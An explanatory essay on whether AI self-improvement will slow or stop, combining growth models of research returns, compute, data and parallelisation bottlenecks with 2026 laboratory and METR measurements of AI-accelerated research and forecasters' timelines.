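Chance also makes small gains hard to detect. If an agent solves half of 50 tasks, its score will typically vary by about 7 percentage points from run to run. To detect a gain of 2 percentage points by the same standards as the engineer with the metal bar, researchers would need about 9,800 independent tasks for each version of the agent. A loop that accepts every apparent gain would adopt many harmful changes, but requiring gains to be well established would stop it long before real improvements ran out.

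*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) derives a general version of this limit. If a loop approves a change only when the measured gain outweighs both the possible losses on other tasks and the measurement error, there is a level beyond which it can't approve any more changes. This ceiling on the loop comes from the approval rule and the quality of the test, so better measurement would raise it.

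A plateau would show a general ceiling on self-improvement only if it remained after researchers replaced the model, the search method and the test, and increased the budget. None of these experiments made all four changes. Most either changed the harness around a frozen model or trained a model that took no part in the research. Only the leading laboratories regularly use one generation of models to help build the next.

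## Growth models: whether bottlenecks slow or stop improvement

Growth models are meant to represent a whole laboratory whose AI systems do the research that improves them, which those experiments could not do. They reduce the laboratory to a few quantities and are used to calculate what happens if this process runs for years. The equations come from the economics of technological progress, and most disagreement is about which numbers to put into them.

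### The basic loop

The simplest model keeps the number of chips fixed and lets AI do all the research. It has three steps:

1. Software efficiency, *S*, is the amount of useful AI work that a laboratory gets from each chip. It grows with *E*, the total research effort so far, as *S* = *E*ʳ. The exponent *r* is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total effort doubles.
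2. With twice the efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to *S*.
3. To double *S*, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
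|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | about 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 53 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

None of these cases has a ceiling. Low returns slow growth without capping it, as in Bostrom's formula, so an estimate of *r* below 1 is evidence against an intelligence explosion but not for a ceiling. When *r* is 1.2, the model's problem is the opposite of a ceiling, since infinitely many doublings fit into about nine years.

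### How large the returns are

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first rate divided by the second. It can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found they were in several industries in a 2020 paper. They calculated that the research behind each doubling of Moore's law had risen eighteenfold, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom. That rise amounts to just over four doublings of research effort. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, so *r* for chips was about 5, far above 1.

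The figures for AI software are much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. The efficiency figure is based mainly on how much less computing power models need over time to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The two rates are almost equal, which gives an estimated *r* of 1.07.

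Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives two more.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
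|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

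Most of these ranges include 1, where the model's behaviour changes. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ about tenfold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Work that only people can do

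The three proposed limits affect different parts of the model. Shallow perception makes useful data and experiments scarcer, ambiguous problems leave work that AI cannot take over, and poor organisation reduces how much each extra researcher contributes.

Take the fuzzy problems first. Suppose people must still do 20% of the work at their old pace, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

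1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*s*),

which is 3.6 when *s* is 10, 4.8 when *s* is 100, and never more than 5.

This breaks the loop, because effort no longer grows with efficiency. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and research effort has been growing 2.4-fold a year, so all research to date equals about 14 months of work at today's pace. If research now jumps to five times that pace and stays there, efficiency doubles in under ten weeks and is 32 times higher after four years, but a thousandfold gain takes more than 70 years. Efficiency still has no ceiling, but people living through this would see a burst of progress followed by a near-plateau.

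The human share need not stay at 20%, though. If it falls to 10% and then 5%, the maximum speed-up rises to 10 times and then 20 times, so the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating only 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, provided that slow progress on the tasks only humans can do never becomes a bottleneck. With bottlenecks, extra AI workers add less and less and growth trails off, unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate.

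Tadepalli turns this into a second condition for an explosion. Efficiency must grow fast enough, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough. Neither can make up for the other, because the human tasks limit progress unless more of them are automated, and automation without more efficiency only spreads the same chips over more tasks.

To estimate the second condition, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains.

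The result is 3.45 on the same scale as *r*, well above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor.

The figure of 3.45 depends on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which fits METR's software and research tasks better than tasks with less clear goals. Choosing between two research proposals may take an expert only ten minutes, yet models in the *TASTE* experiment were barely better than chance at it. If AI remains unable to make some research judgements however long its time horizon grows, the human share of the work will stop shrinking. In the simple calculation above, a human share that stayed at 5% would limit the total speed-up to a factor of 20.

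### Experiments and computing power

Research also takes experiments, which run on chips. A system that learns little from each experiment needs more of them, and the basic loop holds the number of chips fixed. Economists often represent this with the formula

output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The substitution parameter, ρ, describes how easily one can replace the other. When it is negative they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and a shortage of either holds back the whole kitchen. The table shows research output when labour grows and computing power does not. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

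| Research labour, compared with today | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same calculation for −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A laboratory that has reached one of these limits still makes discoveries, at twice or 32 times its old rate.

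The equal weights matter as much as ρ. They mean that a small percentage increase in labour would help as much today as the same percentage increase in computing power. If labour instead has 80% of the weight, because laboratories own more chips than their staff can use well, the maximum speed-up with a ρ of −0.2 is more than 3,000 times. If labour has 20%, the maximum is about 3 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI laboratories can substitute between researchers and chips, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory that can easily replace researchers with chips will buy more chips per researcher. The strength of this response gives the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Researchers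 and chips are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

The same data produced two contradictory estimates. Counting raw computing power gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so chips and researchers looked like good substitutes. Counting the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the leading models grew so quickly that one full-sized experiment became more expensive.

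The conditions for an intelligence explosion depend on whether labour can replace computing power. If it can, the returns to research must exceed 1, which the estimates allow. If it can't, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate can settle whether bottlenecks slow or stop improvement. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The first estimate uses better data, but the answer changed when they took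 account of model size, which should not have happened if that estimate described research correctly.

Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, in which ρ is 0 and computing power has about two thirds of the weight. Doubling research labour then raises output by only 26%, and the effective returns to research fall to about a third of what they were. None of the central estimates of *r* would stay above 1 after such a cut. Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use, so the 49% figure doesn't allow for this bottleneck.

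### The dispute over data

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) describes three ways data could be scarce. A laboratory may need more data of the kind it already has, better examples of skills already in that data, or data on skills missing from it. Davidson thinks such shortages could well delay the point at which AI matches people at AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgement.

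Once AI reaches that point, the quantity of data worries Davidson less. Software progress partly consists of getting the same capability from less data, and a laboratory can use the same data in every experiment. But he expects two other problems:

- Laboratories now improve their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations, which can only raise quality towards the level of the best people. Beyond that, AI has to create better examples than any that exist.
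- Models understand today's methods because people have written millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use them. When AI invents a new method, there is no such library. A model that learns slowly from few examples may be worse at using its own invention than at using the method it replaced. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax".

Davidson argues that these problems will slow the loop without stopping its acceleration, because each later step faces about the same handicap. In the basic model with *r* at 1.2, making every doubling take 50% longer lengthens the whole run from about 9 years to 14, but each doubling is still 11% shorter than the last. The argument fails if the handicap grows, and an increase of more than about 12% per doubling would make each doubling longer than the last.

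The abstraction barrier would matter here. If each new method took AI further from concepts that people have written about, and the models remained poor at learning unfamiliar concepts, the handicap would grow. Davidson expects better learning methods to remove this handicap eventually. People show that learning from few examples is possible, but no laboratory has yet built a system that does it as well in all domains.

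Davidson also concedes that some software improvements may work well only because models keep getting bigger. This matters more for the growth model than either data problem. If software progress would be half as fast with the computing power used for training held constant, the estimate of *r* halves too, and he accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion. He classes this as a shortage of computing power rather than of data.

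Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* collected objections to his general view before this essay appeared. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI research draws on many skills that people learn only by experience, such as running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings would not be enough and the first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could add several years.

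Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading laboratories, reports a shortage of experts to design them. He says trying to go too fast produces "slop". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took decades because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on real roads.

McIntyre's evidence is the most direct, but it concerns present methods, which Davidson expects AI to replace. The comparison with cars is weaker for AI research than for most other work, because a failed training run wastes money but doesn't injure anyone. Reed's objection is harder to answer, because better learning methods can't extract knowledge that no data contain, but it implies only a delay. Transformer notes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing, and the sceptics' guesses range from about five years to 20 or more.

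### Many researchers at once

When researchers duplicate each other's work, adding more of them produces a less than proportional gain. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress. The returns to research, *r*, are proportional to λ, so halving λ halves *r*.

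Historical estimates of *r* already include the duplication that occurs in human laboratories, but they don't show whether the same λ would hold for a million copies of one model. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models assume it would, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, usually several times over.

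Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, and researchers have to avoid repeating each other and combine what they learn. At any moment, then, there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology and distinguishes three cases:

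- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the basic model's results stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Whether bottlenecks slow or stop improvement depends partly on how much AI models differ from one another. Trammell writes that similarity could slow progress even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Present models share so many biases that Trammell considers it a severe limitation. But neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so AI teams could eventually become more varied than human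 ones.

Even the third case limits only acceleration, since exponential growth has no maximum. Nobody has good measurements of how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise that size. The team experiments so far have mostly used small groups and set tasks, so they can't provide this measurement.

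### How short a round can get

If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, then in the basic model all the doublings after the 22nd take less than nine months combined. But real laboratories need time to design, train and test each successor, so Ord treats the generation time, the time for one cycle of improvement, as a separate quantity.

He proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. In a 1985 example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

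If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, however small, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, no matter how much each round adds. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists. An agent can revise its harness in seconds, but improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology takes decades. The faster kinds of improvement affect only a small part of the system, so they will probably run out early if the rest of the system stays the same.

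Even with such a minimum, growth could be extremely fast. If each round took a month and doubled capability, a year would bring a 4,000-fold gain. The minimum could also take a long time to matter. In the example with *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes more than a month until efficiency has risen about four-million-fold, and some other limit may take effect before then.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that would rule out runaway growth. Suppose capability *I* grows at a rate of at least *aI*ᵖ, starting from *I*₀. If *p* is above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of

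*I*₀^(1 − *p*) / (*a*(*p* − 1)).

If capability starts at 1, with *a* at 0.5 a year and *p* at 1.2, it becomes infinite after ten years. If *p* is 1 or less and *a* stays bounded, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the basic loop, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so the threshold at *p* = 1 is the same as the earlier one at *r* = 1. Jafari and colleagues propose that laboratories estimate *p* from their records of power use, data transfer and test scores, and use measures such as power caps to keep growth within safe bounds.

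Passing this test would offer only limited reassurance, because capability can still grow exponentially forever if *p* is exactly 1. The value of *p* may also change as capability rises, which is why Ord doubts that measurements over a limited range can rule out an explosion.

### Models that contain a ceiling

Some models level off, because their designers set a maximum. Davidson and Houlden assume that once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency can rise by another 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. That would be 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent pace, with effective computing power for training growing about tenfold a year.

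*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows more clearly what a ceiling does to the loop. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = share of gains passed on × strength of feedback / rate at which research gets harder.

The share passed on is the part of AI's contribution that survives testing and reaches the next system. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this number. The length of a cycle also limits how fast improvements can build on one another. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement can double at most every six months, however much research the laboratory does.

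The paper then assumes that present methods have a fixed maximum capability and that research becomes ever harder as capability approaches it. Under these assumptions, the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1, so any explosion ends. The rows of this table differ only in the strength of feedback.

| Strength of feedback | Years to reach half the maximum | Years to reach 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
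| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The values are illustrative, and the 24 years in the first row is a choice based on surveys of experts. Feedback brings capability near its maximum much sooner but doesn't change the maximum. Even in the second row, where the reproduction number never exceeds 1, capability reaches 80% 22 years sooner with feedback.

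The maximum also applies to a particular set of methods rather than to AI in general, so a new kind of model could raise it and start another burst of growth. If laboratories learn enough from each other, the reproduction number for the whole group can be above 1 even when each laboratory's own number is below 1. Poor organisation inside each laboratory therefore need not prevent an explosion across the industry.

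Two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note for METR (2026). Acceleration could fade for lack of data, experiments or computing power, or because AI becomes good at improving algorithms but not at the rest of AI research. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms, and they think laboratories could release much more data on this than they have.

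## AI laboratories' records and forecasters' judgements

During 2026, the leading laboratories published some of the data that growth models lack. Their figures show how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it finishes and, in Anthropic's case, how quickly AI models are improving. Most of the figures come from companies that sell the models being measured, and an AI model often did the scoring.

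### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, it was writing over 90% of code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which draws on a securities filing. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, according to the same filing. Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise for the previous quarter and said even that figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

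Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer, because no one would have spent that time on them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts to measure who leads the work rather than who types it. It estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if those ratings are accurate, the 26% may not include the most important decisions.

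OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports daily bills of up to $23,000.

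The 46% covers only short research tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it isn't the share of all such tasks that AI can do. Researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, and they may delegate harder ones as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The company's method could also overstate the agents' success. In the September report that preceded this one, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged success, and the results left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which are probably most common on fuzzy problems.

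### Fixed goals and choices of direction

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code is, so the 52-fold figure means little by itself, but the test is the same for each model and the results have risen steeply.

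Agents have also done well on a problem with a less clearly defined method. Anthropic asked them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

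To study judgement, Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next move. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher about 42% of the time, which would make it useful for a second opinion but a poor replacement for the researcher.

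| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code (Anthropic) | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 | timing and correctness checks |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks (Anthropic) | 26%, November 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude |
| Better next step than a researcher who went off course (Anthropic) | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Claude |
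| Research and development led by AI (Anthropic) | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's models |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided (OpenAI) | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | OpenAI's estimate |

The "open-ended" tasks in the second row are less ambiguous than they sound. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew at the start how to fix the problem, but a fix would be easy to recognise because the jobs would stop crashing. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, when a person would have needed two or three days.

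### Why far more code brings only about twice the progress

The best evidence on the pace of improvement comes from outsiders. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

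Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions don't seem to have exaggerated the company's progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times.

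So the amount of code per engineer has risen perhaps 45-fold and the pace of progress about twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a large increase in labour should be expected to have a much smaller effect on capability. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Capability depends on software and on the computing power that goes into training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so software did. If software used to provide half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it provided two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.
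2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that AI speeds them up about twelvefold, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions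 accurately.

Estimates also differ on how much researchers would have to speed up to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would have to work about five times as fast, and mentions another model that puts the figure at around eight. Anthropic had implied about 40. If Anthropic was right, either its staff are now speeding up far more than they think or something besides their labour has helped.

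### Chips for experiments

Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Progress becomes 2.1 times as fast if labour quadruples and computing power stays the same, and four times as fast if both quadruple. Allowing for extra chips for experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because chips for experiments are budgeted separately.

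The dispute affects what we can infer about bottlenecks from the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold acceleration from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of computing power. For example, with the substitution parameter ρ at −1 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research output, which is less than Cotra's first step requires. Milder claims, in which the shortage takes effect later, remain possible. If Tadepalli is right about the chips, more of the strong claims remain possible too.

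OpenAI's records suggest that chips are scarce. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training on those models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computing power. The training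 figure also bears on how high a ceiling might be, because Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the room for better software shrinks a thousandfold if 10²⁶ operations are enough to match top human experts.

### Compounding gains or lossy ones

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because the judgement of a great researcher can't come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and assess results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. The company considers the first unlikely, since it has "not yet seen that curve bend", and thinks the evidence points to the second.

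It also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because choosing them is only a single-digit percentage of the work. This claim is too strong. If humans still had to do 5% of the work, the total speed-up could not exceed 20 times, which would be an enormous change but would not keep compounding.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the case for real but limited gains in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. An intelligence explosion requires a loop that runs by itself, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential:

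- Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error rate on a test. The best researchers get many improvements to work together without spoiling anything else. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.
- Extra agents bring less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
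- Managers have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they are unlikely to leave it to an AI. Lambert considers this a minor friction, but a permanent one.

Lambert's historical example is AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically choosing a network's design and settings. It attracted great excitement while Lambert was a doctoral student but never changed the job. The comparison slightly understates what present agents can do, since they can also read papers, write code and find out why an experiment failed.

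Anthropic answers the first point by arguing that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which agents are good at. This answer is convincing for progress within the present approach, which Lambert also expects to speed up, but less so if only a new approach can end a plateau.

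On the second point, the data don't yet cover the numbers of agents in dispute. In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about three agents per person, which is roughly the number Lambert thinks is clearly worthwhile. The median researcher's daily spending rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, so the prediction may soon be testable.

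METR's assessment partly supports both sides. A doubled pace of progress is hard to reconcile with a straight-line trend, but the amount of code increased 45-fold, so progress certainly sped up by much less than code output grew.

### Whether any record shows a plateau

None of these records shows improvement levelling off. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so Anthropic's recent acceleration seems to be in addition to that earlier one.

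The two accelerations don't establish an explosion, since each could be a growth spurt from a new method or a larger model. A LessWrong user replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that they fit a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump without the faster growth fits less well, but with so few models the two patterns are hard to tell apart. The tests behind Anthropic's index are also increasingly saturated, so the index could flatten while the models keep improving.

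The levels AI has reached are better evidence about the three proposed limits than the trends are. Of the three, difficulty with ambiguous problems best fits the gaps in what AI can do. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program even when it matters more. People also stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers see "signs of life".

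A shortage of clear tests can't easily explain the agents' weakest result, a 25% success rate on code that serves a model, because such code can be tested for correct output and speed. The work may just be difficult, for example because it involves large programs and specialised chips with few public examples to learn from. If so, more training on that kind of work should help.

There is little sign that shallow perception is holding back this research. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading logs and charts, and the agents did best at that. Organisation clearly matters, since Anthropic has more code than its staff can review and more new ideas than it can pursue, but these are shortages of human attention. A long list of ideas may still repeat the same few, and counts of agents, code and experiments don't measure that repetition.

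### What forecasters expect

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the result surprised METR's own team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An error this large should reduce confidence in any precise date, though one case doesn't show that forecasters are always too cautious.

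Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. That inference depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics, where a proof checker can verify results.

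Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave later dates for when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this century. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records.

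These dates are closer than they look. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's assessment. Its milestone also covers every such occupation, so a single profession that is difficult for AI could delay it by decades, while AI could automate its own research much earlier.

Forecast dates also reveal little about a ceiling. Two people could both choose 2030 even if one expects progress to stop just above the best human experts and the other expects it to continue a millionfold further. A late date might reflect slow experiments, scarce chips or cautious customers, none of which limits what AI can eventually do. Forecasters have no experience of systems far beyond human level, so their views about the height of a plateau rest on the same arguments and growth models as everyone else's.

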